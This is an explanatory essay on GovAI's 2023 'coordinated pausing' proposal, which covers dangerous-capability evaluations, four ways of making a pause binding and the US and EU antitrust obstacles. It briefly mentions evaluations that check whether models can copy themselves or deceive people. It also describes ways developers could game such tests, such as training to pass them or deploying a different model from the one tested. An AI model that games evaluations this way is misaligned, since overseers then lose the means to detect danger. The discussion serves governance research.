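# GovAI's 2023 "Coordinated pausing" proposal and its antitrust obstacles

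## How a coordinated pause would run, from failed test to resumption

Coordinated pausing is a proposed arrangement among the companies that build the most capable AI models. When one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, that company stops work on it and the others stop work on similar models until investigators understand the danger and safeguards are in place. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, developed the scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). They described four versions, from voluntary pausing to a legal duty, and named antitrust law as a main obstacle.

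The proposal grew out of dangerous capabilities evaluations, a new kind of test that checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to build a biological weapon. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early access to ARC Evals (now METR), the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center. ARC Evals also tested Claude and Claude 2, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. The team found no such capabilities in the versions it tested, but it warned that developers would have to check carefully whether any stronger model could copy itself without human help or cause catastrophic harm.

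The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter of 22 March 2023 with more than 31,000 signatures, proposed a much blunter pause that would begin immediately, regardless of test results. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not do so quickly.

Experts supported both testing and pausing, at least in the abstract. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 specialists in April and May 2023 what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do. Of the 51 who answered, 98% agreed that these companies should run dangerous capabilities evaluations. Alaga and Schuett give the support for pausing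 development after a bad result as 93%, but the survey's table shows 47 of 51, or 92.2%. Respondents who worked at AI companies supported pausing less strongly than the rest (an average of 1.4 against 1.9, on a scale from −2 to 2), though the difference was not statistically significant. Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording of their questions had increased agreement. The item on pausing also did not specify whether a company's rivals should stop as well.

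*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) recommended that a developer delay or pause its own training run if evaluation results were worrying enough. But if only that developer stops, its competitors can continue towards the same danger with models similar to the one that failed. Alaga and Schuett therefore asked how frontier developers could coordinate a pause when one of them discovers such a danger, and how desirable and feasible that would be. Frontier developers are those building models close to or beyond the most capable in existence.

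An agreement between competitors to pause work raises problems under competition law, and participants in a workshop held alongside the survey had already named antitrust as a barrier. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some types, such as price fixing between rivals, as illegal per se, without weighing any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harms and benefits to competition. In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition. Its third paragraph exempts an agreement that improves production or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the gain, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

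### The five steps

Developers evaluate their models. If a model fails, its developer pauses, and the others pause too when they learn of it. An investigation follows, and work resumes once the models meet a safety standard. In a hypothetical example, four frontier developers, A, B, C and D, compete with each other. A is halfway through training a large model, and B is training one of similar size and design. C finished a similar model last year, which passed C's own tests, and now sells access to it over the internet. D is slightly behind the others and publishes its models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy.

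The first step, evaluation, covers only frontier models. A developer can write and run the tests itself, have an outside specialist such as ARC Evals or Apollo Research do both, or run tests that someone else wrote. Developers could also examine each other's models, though only 59% of the survey respondents who rated that idea agreed with it. In 2023 the main constraint on this step was a shortage of tests. Alaga and Schuett knew of ready-to-use evaluations for power-seeking behaviour but none for weapons development, although outside testers working for OpenAI had probed GPT-4 for information about weapons.

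By default, nothing forces developers to run the tests, and testing delays release, so some will be tempted to skip it. Alaga and Schuett suggest several checks. Employees could report a skipped evaluation to an ethics board, an internal audit team or a regulator. An outside body could have the right to read documents, interview staff and attend meetings. A developer that had signed a binding commitment might be liable for breaking it, and one that broke a statute would probably be fined. The same tools can be used to check whether developers really pause. In the example, A runs a biological weapons test during training, and the model fails because it can guide someone with no laboratory experience through making a dangerous pathogen.

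The second step falls on A alone, which must now pause four things:

- development of the failed model and of similar models, including fine-tuning (further training that adjusts a model's behaviour);
- deployment of the failed model and of similar models;
- access to similar models that A has already released, which A must restrict;
- publication of related research, so that nobody else can quickly build the same capability.

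Alaga and Schuett think A should arguably stop the related research too, but they are less certain about that. All this is expensive, and Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to plan for it by lining up other projects for the idle computers and not promising customers a release date.

For the third step, B, C and D have to find out about the failed test. A could write to them directly, or report it in a blog post or an incident database. It could also tell a third party that passes the news on, such as a regulator, a shared auditor or the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Alaga and Schuett suggest that using a third party may also ease the antitrust problem.

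In the survey, 96% agreed that labs should report accidents and near misses to state actors and to other labs, while 42% agreed that labs should notify other labs before deploying a powerful model, which ranked last of 50 practices. A failed weapons test is much closer to a near miss than to a product launch, so the higher figure is probably the better guide to how willing companies would be to tell each other about one. One developer had already begun something similar. Testimony in a *partial transcript of recent senate hearing discussing ai* mentions a pilot of "a responsible disclosure process with other AI companies" for biological and similar risks.

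Once the other developers hear of the failed test, B stops its training run. C has to restrict its customers' access to a model that has never failed a test, and it immediately starts losing revenue. D shelves its next model but cannot recall the copies of its last one, which is why Alaga and Schuett say that participants should not release the weights of frontier models at all. All three also hold back related papers. The pause includes them because similar models can be expected to develop similar capabilities, and without a scheme at least some developers would probably keep enlarging or selling theirs. Compliance checks matter more in this step than in the second, because B, C and D have to pause over a test that another developer's model failed.

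During the pause, the fourth step, A isolates the model from outside networks and guards it against theft. It then tries to find out why the model failed, retrains it to be safer, and prepares controls for any later release, such as limiting access to a few users at first. A does most of this itself, though the auditor that ran the test can help and outside researchers can repeat the test. Rivals could help in theory, but Alaga and Schuett doubt that antitrust and confidentiality concerns would allow it. B, C and D also make their own models safer and strengthen their controls where appropriate. A third party should probably oversee the whole investigation.

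The last step is resumption, which requires the models to reach a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting it higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause, so A's model might have to pass a harder and more varied set of tests than the one it failed. They expect the decision to require case-by-case judgement. Each developer could decide for itself, the developers could vote (which raises antitrust concerns again), or an auditor, industry body or regulator could decide for all of them. The choice matters a great deal to C, which has lost sales every week even though its own model has not failed a test. Without a commitment or law, Alaga and Schuett expect the other developers to want to restart before the one whose model failed.

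### Where the procedure can fail

The scheme depends on models failing tests, but Alaga and Schuett do not say what result counts as failing. They want the danger threshold to be very high, because a pause is so intrusive, but they also want it to catch every dangerous model. They leave the balance between these aims to later research. A threshold set too high would let dangerous models through, while one set too low would trigger pauses over models that turn out to be harmless. Alaga and Schuett worry that people would then take justified warnings less seriously.

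"Similar" is just as open to interpretation. It could be measured by architecture, size, training data or computing power, and Alaga and Schuett don't choose among them. C would certainly argue that its model differs from A's in whichever respect counts. An independent auditor could settle the dispute, but it would have to use its own discretion, possibly with billions of dollars of other companies' revenue at stake. The lack of a measure looks like the most serious weakness in the procedure, because without one nobody can say who has to stop in the third step.

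Developers might also train their models to pass the tests without making them less dangerous. Alaga and Schuett propose private test questions, partly secret methods, and long evaluations with people involved at several stages to make the tests harder to game. A simpler way to cheat is to test one model and release another. The version of GPT-4 that outsiders examined was not the version OpenAI deployed. To detect a swap, an auditor could compare the two models' answers on a secret set of questions, or a computing provider could confirm that their weights match.

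Companies could also abuse the scheme in the opposite way, by raising false alarms. A company in the lead could dishonestly declare a failure in order to freeze its competitors, and one that has fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Alaga and Schuett propose letting other researchers see how a test was run, and argue that whistleblowers make it risky to attempt a fraud that needs several teams. This openness is in tension with the secrecy they recommend to prevent gaming. An auditor that sees everything and publishes only part of it could perhaps reconcile the two, but a developer testing its own models would struggle to do so.

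Some safety techniques also make models more capable, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers steer its further training. A could therefore finish its safety work during the pause with a stronger model than it started with. Alaga and Schuett would limit the data and computing power available for such work and cap the capability gain it may produce. Capabilities could also jump when the pause ends if B spends it improving its methods on small models and then applies them all at full scale. Alaga and Schuett reply that the restrictions must slow capabilities research as well as deployment. But they were unsure whether the pause should stop research, as opposed to publication, so their reply requires a broader pause than the one they firmly recommend.

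Alaga and Schuett thought the fear that Chinese companies would catch up during a pause was overblown. They expected American pauses to be too short to matter much and US export controls on advanced chips to hold Chinese companies back. They also thought that fear of the Chinese Communist Party gave those companies less reason to build frontier language models. Later events have weakened this last argument. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the frontier. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot might have closed that gap. The export-control argument has held up better. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) reported that the lag might be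 as long as nine months, partly because of the controls.

It is doubtful that pauses would be short, because the scheme sets no time limit and work resumes only when the safety threshold is met. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from AI very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China. Lifland is discussing superintelligent AI, however, and fixing one model's biological knowledge could be much faster. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, would rather ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, since Chinese developers rely partly on smuggled chips and on distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. If they are right, a pause that restricts access to American models could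 slow Chinese developers a little too.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has a different objection to the pauses proposed in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues for slowing AI progress now but says the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

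This is a strong objection to the open letter's six-month halt but a weaker one to coordinated pausing, which starts only once a dangerous model exists. ARC Evals had found nothing dangerous enough in GPT-4 or Claude to trigger a pause, so on those results the scheme would not have stopped any developer in 2023. Alaga and Schuett count the chance to study a dangerous model among the main benefits, since much earlier safety research had relied on theory or toy examples. Part of Amodei's point still holds. A model can fail a biological weapons test because of what it knows, without being able to deceive anyone or act on its own. A pause over A's model could therefore teach researchers a good deal about preventing misuse but very little about keeping AI agents under control.

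## Four ways to make the pause binding

When A's model fails its test, B, C and D lose money by pausing over a danger that nobody has found in their own models, so something has to hold them to the pause. Alaga and Schuett describe four arrangements that might do so, each dividing the work differently.

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
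| Who evaluates | Developers, outsiders or both | An outside auditor | The shared auditor | An outside auditor |
| Who notifies the others | Developers, by publishing results | The developer whose model failed | The shared auditor | The regulator |
| Who monitors | Whistleblowers | The other developers | The shared auditor | The regulator |
| Who enforces | Nobody, beyond public pressure | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The shared auditor | The regulator, through fines |
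| Who decides on resumption | Each developer | The developers together | The shared auditor | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regard voluntary pausing as a stopgap and would prefer any of the alternatives. They think a pausing agreement would still not be ideal, and that a mutual auditor comes closest to being both desirable and feasible. Eventually, they want a legal duty to pause.

### Voluntary pausing

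Under voluntary pausing, developers make no commitment to pause, and no law requires them to. The public expects them to publish evaluation results, perhaps in short summary reports, before they release a frontier model or publish related research. Outside researchers then have a "public commentary period" to examine the results and raise concerns. Serious concerns might pressure the developer and its rivals into pausing, but each company decides for itself how long to pause.

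The main advantage is that this could begin at once. Nobody has to negotiate a contract or pass a law, and in 2023 some developers were already running evaluations. Public expectations can also change faster than a contract or a statute, so developers could adapt quickly if a model turned out to be more dangerous than they had thought.

The main weakness is that nobody can make a developer comply. Money, prestige or national interest may outweigh bad publicity, and Alaga and Schuett warn that public pressure could fade if pauses are rare and the media lose interest. The open letter of March 2023 is a discouraging precedent. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow. But the letter's supporters could not cite a failed test, and a published one would give campaigners a much stronger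 case.

That assumes developers publish enough for outsiders to judge. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, found that in December 2025 public reporting on outside assessments was still sparse and inconsistent, and often left out the methods. An early critic of Alaga and Schuett's paper pointed out that a developer could supply a dangerous model to individual clients under confidential deals, without the public or its rivals knowing. The critic suspected that such deals bring in a large share of developers' revenue, but had no figures. Alaga and Schuett's paper doesn't answer this objection. It describes deployment as making a model available to the public, and under voluntary pausing only a whistleblower would be likely to reveal a private sale.

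A slightly firmer variation has each developer publish a soft commitment, such as a blog post promising to test its models and to pause if anyone finds dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett thought a Google DeepMind post was a promising sign, but the post did not say which evaluations the company ran, set any thresholds or explicitly commit the company to pausing. Chen, who reviewed the paper in a comment on the forum LessWrong, noted that developers could easily abandon commitments they had made separately and could break without penalty.

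Until a binding scheme exists, Alaga and Schuett want independent researchers and civil society groups to press developers to run evaluations, publish the results and pause when necessary. They also want these groups to campaign for binding commitments and eventually for legislation.

### A pausing agreement

A pausing agreement is a contract between developers. Each promises to have a third party test its models, to tell the others about any failure, and to stop the agreed activities until the models reach the safety threshold. The developers monitor one another, and an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes.

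The main benefit is a legally enforceable commitment, which developers could probably adopt sooner than governments could pass a law. But Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign. They also dislike leaving enforcement entirely to private companies, because they think democratic institutions should be involved if a model seriously threatens public safety. The agreement might also violate antitrust law. The paper leaves that question to specialists, but a month later Schuett said in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023) that such an agreement between labs was "probably just illegal".

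Chen thought the paper had not given developers a strong enough reason to accept the losses from pausing. It is obvious why a company should not release a dangerous model, but less obvious why it should stop training one that stays inside the company. Alaga and Schuett argue briefly that it should, because a model can cause harm before its release if its developer uses it internally, or if someone leaks or steals it.

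Each developer could make a separate agreement with a third party instead of signing one collective contract. Alaga and Schuett suggest the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which could make pausing a condition of membership. Members would have to tell the Forum when one of their models failed a test, and pause when the Forum told them that another member's model had failed. The Forum would not run the tests itself. They recommended that the Forum's four founders adopt this rule and give the Forum a mandate to oversee their evaluations.

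The early critic was more hopeful about this variation, since the Forum is at least separate from any single member and could suspend or expel one that broke the rules. But the membership terms bind only members, so expelling B could free it from the pause it had just ignored. The Forum would need a commitment that outlasts membership, or a penalty that B has to pay when it leaves.

### What a breach would have to cost

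Alaga and Schuett worry that a developer might break the contract and pay the penalty. In many countries, it is difficult or impossible to force a company to keep its promise rather than pay for breaking it. Whether a penalty deters a breach therefore depends on its size and on the chance of getting caught.

In a made-up example, ignoring a pause is worth $1.5 billion to B, and the other developers detect a breach half the time. A fine then costs B half its face value on average, so it must exceed $3 billion to deter B. With a $1 billion fine, B could still expect a net gain of $1 billion from cheating.

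More generally, the fine must exceed the gain from cheating divided by the probability of detection. If an auditor with access to B's systems could catch nine breaches in ten, a fine of about $1.7 billion would be enough. If the chance of detection were one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $15 billion. Alaga and Schuett also expect a breach to severely damage a developer's reputation. In the original example, if getting caught also cost B $1 billion in lost business, a fine of just over $2 billion would deter it.

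A fixed fine can quickly become too small in a fast-growing industry. If B's business doubles, and the value of ignoring a pause doubles with it to $3 billion, the fine has to exceed $6 billion. This is a good argument for Alaga and Schuett's suggestion that penalties should be large and tied to revenue. If B's annual revenue started at $10 billion, a fine of slightly more than 30% of annual revenue would work both before and after the growth. It would work less well against a start-up with a very promising model but few sales.

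Large penalties also face a legal difficulty that the paper does not discuss. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty far above a reasonable estimate of the harm, and the harm from a catastrophe that has not happened is hard to estimate. A statute could probably set such large fines more easily than a contract could.

Alaga and Schuett also suggest pressing cloud providers to write pauses into their terms of service and restrict developers' access to computing power during a pause. B would then gain less by cheating, since it could not finish training its model without the computers. But this would work only against developers that rent their computing power. Google and Microsoft are both cloud providers and AI developers, so they would have to apply the rule to themselves.

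The early critic had a different reason for expecting contractual penalties to fail, which was that companies have little business incentive to uphold such a contract with their competitors. When disputes over the terms arose, the companies would quietly drop the penalties to avoid trouble with antitrust authorities. This seems too pessimistic about a breach by one company. If B kept training while C was losing sales, C would have a strong motive to claim the penalty. The objection is more convincing when all the developers want to restart, because then none of them gains from enforcing the contract. The paper proposes no remedy for that within a pausing agreement, which is one reason to bring in an outsider.

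### A mutual auditor

With a mutual auditor, developers each sign a contract with the same outside organisation and authorise it to test all their frontier models. The auditor writes and updates the evaluations with input from the developers. If a model fails, the auditor tells all the developers to pause, and none may resume without its permission. Schuett described this to Marketplace as "an intermediate way" between voluntary pausing and government enforcement.

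The main benefit is consistency, since every model faces the same tests and thresholds. An outside auditor is also likely to be less biased than a developer testing its own work, and it can use its access to the models to check, to some extent, whether the developers have paused.

The main weakness is how much power developers would have to give the auditor, whose subjective judgement could cost them billions of dollars. Alaga and Schuett think developers might accept this only if they trust the auditor, the tests are reasonably objective and their main competitors take part, and perhaps not even then. An auditor is also unlikely to have security as good as a leading lab's, so giving it access to every frontier model would give thieves another way to steal them. Testing can also be dangerous, because the auditor deliberately tries to bring out harmful behaviour. Alaga and Schuett compare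 some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities to study it.

Alaga and Schuett make a stronger case that a mutual auditor is desirable than that it is feasible. They rate it about as feasible as a pausing agreement, which they doubt developers would sign. The arrangement also rests on contracts, so a developer could still ignore the auditor and pay damages, although the developer would be more likely to get caught. Even so, they wanted people inside and outside the companies to advocate for a mutual auditor, and policymakers to raise the idea with executives and at the first global summit on AI safety, which Britain was about to host.

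The early critic doubted that the industry would ever settle on one auditor. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett knew of only one organisation that seemed able to do the job, ARC Evals, but they expected others to appear. The critic expected this too, since auditing is profitable and large accounting firms readily build expert teams for new markets, but saw it as the problem. Each developer would look for an auditor credible enough to satisfy outsiders and flexible enough to let the developer's own opinion prevail. Auditors might then compete for clients by being lenient.

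Other fields provide good evidence for this worry. According to *Outsider Oversight* (2022), car owners who can choose their own inspectors pick the more lenient ones, which leads to a race to the bottom. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) warns that companies needing an audit of their algorithms may do the same, and reports that little or nothing prevents auditors from making their audits easy to pass. Frontier developers have even more influence over their assessors. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, which would make it hard for them to order a pause.

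Alaga and Schuett had answered part of the objection with a variation that uses several auditors. Some developers might hire specialist evaluators, while others might choose large firms such as KPMG or Deloitte, which would subcontract the technical work. If any auditor found a failure, every developer would have to pause. Developers would not need to agree on a single auditor, and a wider range of tests could uncover more kinds of danger. They concede that agreeing on one danger threshold for many different tests would be difficult, and that the pause would be harder to enforce.

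The paper explains how a pause could spread from one auditor's clients to another's, but not how to keep the auditors strict. The rule that any failure stops everyone helps a little, because a developer with a strict auditor would not fall behind its competitors if its model failed. But it would still lose revenue, and a lenient auditor would spare it that loss.

Later proposals deal with this more directly. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) suggests that a public body could accredit private auditors and set standards for them, and that regulations could forbid conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would add standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation. The critic also objects that auditors might be afraid to order a pause because developers could sue them for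 lost profits. Alaga and Schuett do not address this objection, but it would be eased by another of Brundage and colleagues' recommendations, legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice.

### A legal requirement

Under a legal requirement, every frontier developer must hire an outside auditor to test its models. If a model fails, its developer has to pause and immediately inform a regulator, which alerts the other developers. The auditor then investigates under the regulator's supervision and recommends when work should resume.

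The paper is unclear about how firmly this binds the other developers. Alaga and Schuett describe the regulator as "asking them to also suspend similar activities", but in their summary table, it enforces the coordinated pause. If the regulator can only ask, B, C and D are almost as free as they were under voluntary pausing. To make the pause binding, the law would have to apply to every developer with a similar model.

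A law with that reach would probably achieve the highest compliance, because the regulator could investigate and fine companies. It is also the only arrangement that gives a democratically legitimate body a role in the decision to pause. Its main weakness is that legislation takes time to pass, and many experts fear that models could soon cause severe harm. Developers might also lobby for weaker rules, and a government that favours the industry might expect its regulator not to enforce the rules. Alaga and Schuett nevertheless think the law should eventually require both evaluations and pauses, and they urge governments, especially those of the United States and Britain, to consider this seriously.

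Regulators might be able to act sooner with the powers they already have. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. Alaga and Schuett think the FTC or another regulator might plausibly intervene if a failed test became public. Consumer protection law seems to fit C better than A, whose dangerous model has no customers yet.

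The government could also license private regulators and require developers to hire one, an idea from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets the outcomes, and the regulators compete to find cheaper and more efficient ways of achieving them. They should not be able to compete by being lenient, because a regulator that misses the government's targets can lose its licence. In Alaga and Schuett's adaptation, the regulators would run the evaluations, order pauses and approve when developers can resume work.

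This is the paper's best answer to the problem of lenient auditors, but it demands more of the government than Alaga and Schuett suggest. They say the government would face no pressure to acquire state-of-the-art technical expertise, whereas Hadfield and Clark say governments must develop enough expertise to judge whether the private regulators are achieving the required outcomes. A government could judge the regulators of self-driving cars by counting accidents, but it cannot wait for an attack with biological weapons to find out which regulator was too lenient. Hadfield and Clark therefore propose an expert group to decide whether a testing company's work justifies "high confidence" that a model is safe from such misuse.

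## Testing each version against antitrust law

Contracts, auditors and membership rules all make it likelier that B, C and D will stop when A's model fails. They also make it easier to prove in court that four competitors agreed to hold back their products. Alaga and Schuett say they are not antitrust experts, but they do give developers some advice:

- commit to pausing independently, without discussing it with competitors;
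- report dangerous capabilities without mentioning plans to pause or encouraging others to pause;
- pass the news through a third party, such as an auditor or a regulator;
- keep commercially sensitive information about models private;
- avoid explicit restrictions on price or output from which the developers would profit;
- do not retaliate against developers that stay out of the scheme;
- consult the competition authorities.

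Alaga and Schuett refer to the "EU Competition and Markets Authority", but that body is British. The European Commission and national authorities enforce EU competition law. Alaga and Schuett also warn that American courts may reject a public policy defence if a scheme harms competition.

This advice suits voluntary pausing, but a pausing agreement goes against much of it because the contract is itself a plan to pause that competitors have discussed with each other.

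### Voluntary pausing

Nicholas Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, assesses all four versions under American law in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). Felstead sees little risk in voluntary pausing, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. If A publishes its failed test and B, C and D each decide to stop, they have not agreed to anything, even if they stop in the same week. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough by itself to support a claim of conspiracy.

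The developers could easily lose this protection. A phone call between the heads of B and C that week would look like evidence of an agreement. Even a public statement can be risky. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, whose chief executive had described on an earnings call how a price war with its only rival might end. The FTC treats such statements as invitations to collude, and it does not have to show that the rival accepted. If B announced that it would pause as soon as C and D did, the FTC might treat the announcement the same way.

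OpenAI's charter makes a related promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thinks OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Once the two companies had settled the details, they might have an illegal agreement to restrict output.

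### A pausing agreement

Felstead considers a pausing agreement much riskier. The developers would promise each other to limit the development and supply of their products, which is an output restriction. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily condemn such restrictions as illegal per se.

In that case, the National Collegiate Athletic Association had limited how many football games its member colleges could show on television. The Court did not apply the per se rule, because college sport cannot exist unless the competitors agree on some rules. It weighed the plan under the rule of reason and still struck it down. The four developers would struggle to use the same exception, since they already sell AI models without any shared rule about when to stop. They could argue that judges have too little experience with pauses triggered by safety tests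 to condemn them outright, another ground Felstead mentions for avoiding the per se rule.

They might also make the pause part of a joint project. Until 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department followed guidelines that exempted a restriction from per se treatment if it was reasonably necessary to a collaboration that made the participants more efficient. If A, B, C and D pooled researchers and computers to study the dangerous model, they could present the pause as part of that work. Alaga and Schuett doubted that rivals could help with A's investigation, partly because of antitrust law, but a pause without joint research may be harder to defend.

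Even under the rule of reason, safety may not count as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not defend the ban by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession.

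The four developers would make a similar argument about AI. Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the developers. The engineers had also banned bidding on all projects, safe or dangerous, whereas a coordinated pause begins only after a model fails a test. A court might find these differences persuasive, but a company that relied on them would be taking a large risk.

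Felstead mainly argues that the features that make a pause work also help prove an illegal agreement. The contract records the commitment. A's message to B, C and D is a communication between competitors about what they will and will not sell. To verify the pause, B has to let its rivals see whether it is still training a model, which is itself sensitive information. The penalties show that the developers meant to bind each other. A vaguer understanding would be harder to prove in court but also easier for B to ignore.

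### Separate contracts with a third party

Alaga and Schuett imagined that developers could avoid the problem by each making a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, but American cases on "hub-and-spoke" conspiracies suggest otherwise. In these cases, competitors (the spokes) coordinate through a common partner (the hub) instead of directly.

In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator sent the same letter to eight film distributors, asking each to impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. Each letter named all eight recipients. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy among the distributors, even without proof that they had discussed the plan with each other, because each knew the plan needed the others to take part and went along with it. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court reached a similar result about toy makers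 that had each promised the retailer to limit what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, but only if their competitors did the same.

A mutual auditor's contracts would look much like this. C promises the auditor that it will stop when A's model fails, which makes commercial sense only if A and B have made the same promise. Alaga and Schuett expect developers to sign only if their main competitors take part. A plaintiff could use that condition as evidence that the separate contracts formed a single agreement.

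A hub-and-spoke claim fails without such a link between the competitors. In 2015, a federal appeals court rejected a claim that guitar makers had conspired through the retailer Guitar Center, because each could have had its own reasons for giving in to a large customer. An auditor that examined each developer separately and could pause only the developer whose model had failed would probably be safe for the same reason, but this would no longer be a coordinated pause.

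In the Frontier Model Forum variation, if members adopted a rule requiring them all to pause, a court could also treat the rule as an agreement between them. The engineers' ban on bidding was a membership organisation's rule too, and that did not protect it.

An intermediary does not make it safe to share information either. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) points out that a shared platform can coordinate competitors who never speak to each other. It cites the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software used landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to other landlords. The proposed settlement would still let firms use their own data and public information. If A reports a failed test only to the auditor, the result is confidential, and B, C and D would learn from it that a competitor's product will be late. Publishing the result, as in voluntary pausing,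 would reduce this concern.

Felstead still thinks a mutual auditor is easier to defend than a direct agreement. If the auditor is independent and its tests are objective and leave no room for discretion, developers could plausibly argue for the rule of reason. The auditor might even qualify as a standard-setting body, which American law already judges under that rule. But the argument gets weaker the more the auditor has to decide for itself. Alaga and Schuett expect the decision to resume work to require judgement, and they have no measure of which models are "similar".

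### A legal requirement

If a statute requires developers to pause, the antitrust problem largely disappears, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. But a regulator's request, which may be all that Alaga and Schuett have in mind, gives much less protection than an order. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about and approved their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this did not protect them, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. If B, C and D agreed among themselves to follow a regulator's request, they could be in the same position.

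### European law

Article 101 of the EU treaty specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development". In July 2021 the European Commission applied this to Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group. Their engineers had met regularly to discuss a system that uses a liquid called AdBlue to remove nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. For more than five years the companies had coordinated the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car could travel between refills. Each therefore knew that the others would not compete by cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

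The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total and spared Daimler, which had revealed the cartel. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based solely on limiting technical development, without price fixing or market sharing. A coordinated pause would also limit technical development, so the developers could not defend it by saying they never discussed prices. However, the carmakers held back a cleaner product, while A, B, C and D would hold back dangerous ones. The Commission also accepted some of the carmakers' cooperation, including common quality standards for AdBlue. Shared standards for dangerous capabilities tests would probably be much safer legally than a shared promise to stop.

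The exemption in Article 101(3) gives developers a defence that American law lacks. The Commission accepted this defence in its *CECED* decision, published in 2000, which allowed washing machine makers with more than 95% of European sales to agree to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines. The Commission estimated that the benefit to society from lower pollution was more than seven times the extra cost of more efficient machines.

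A pause over A's model could meet some of the exemption's conditions. C's customers would lose access to a useful product, but they would also be among the people protected from a deliberately spread disease. The pause would have to cover only models that share the danger and last only until developers had fixed it, so the lack of a definition of "similar" would be a legal weakness as well as a practical one. The requirement to leave real competition in place looks hardest to meet. The washing machine makers still competed on price and quality, whereas a pause could stop all competition to build better frontier models while it lasted.

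The developers would have to prove all this themselves. Since 2004, companies have been unable to get the Commission to exempt an agreement in advance, though they can ask for informal guidance on a new question. If the agreement turns out to be illegal, the Commission can fine each developer up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### What a lawsuit could cost

In the United States, both the government and customers can sue, and a court triples the damages of customers who win. Suppose the four developers together have 10 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, and a pause lasts six months. The subscribers pay $1.2 billion during the pause. If competition would have given them a better model for the same money, they have in effect overpaid. A 5% overcharge would come to $60 million, or $180 million when tripled. Each conspirator is liable for the whole amount, so D could owe all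 $180 million even if it had very few of the subscribers.

This is far less than the $1.5 billion that B stood to gain by ignoring a pause in the earlier example, though it leaves out legal costs and possible suits by business customers. But the subscribers would have to prove how good a model would have been if its developer had finished training it. A real lawsuit already alleges that a coordinated slowdown harmed paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The Justice Department can also prosecute agreements that are illegal per se as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

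Felstead argues that the prospect of years in court would put companies off even if they eventually won. A friendly federal administration could not remove that risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs decide for themselves whether to sue.

### Routes to permission

Developers could seek permission in several ways, but most of them would leave some of this risk in place.

| Route | Could it cover a coordinated pause? | Would it protect against private lawsuits? |
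|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Yes, if the Justice Department is willing | No |
| New agency guidelines | Only if the agencies include pauses | No |
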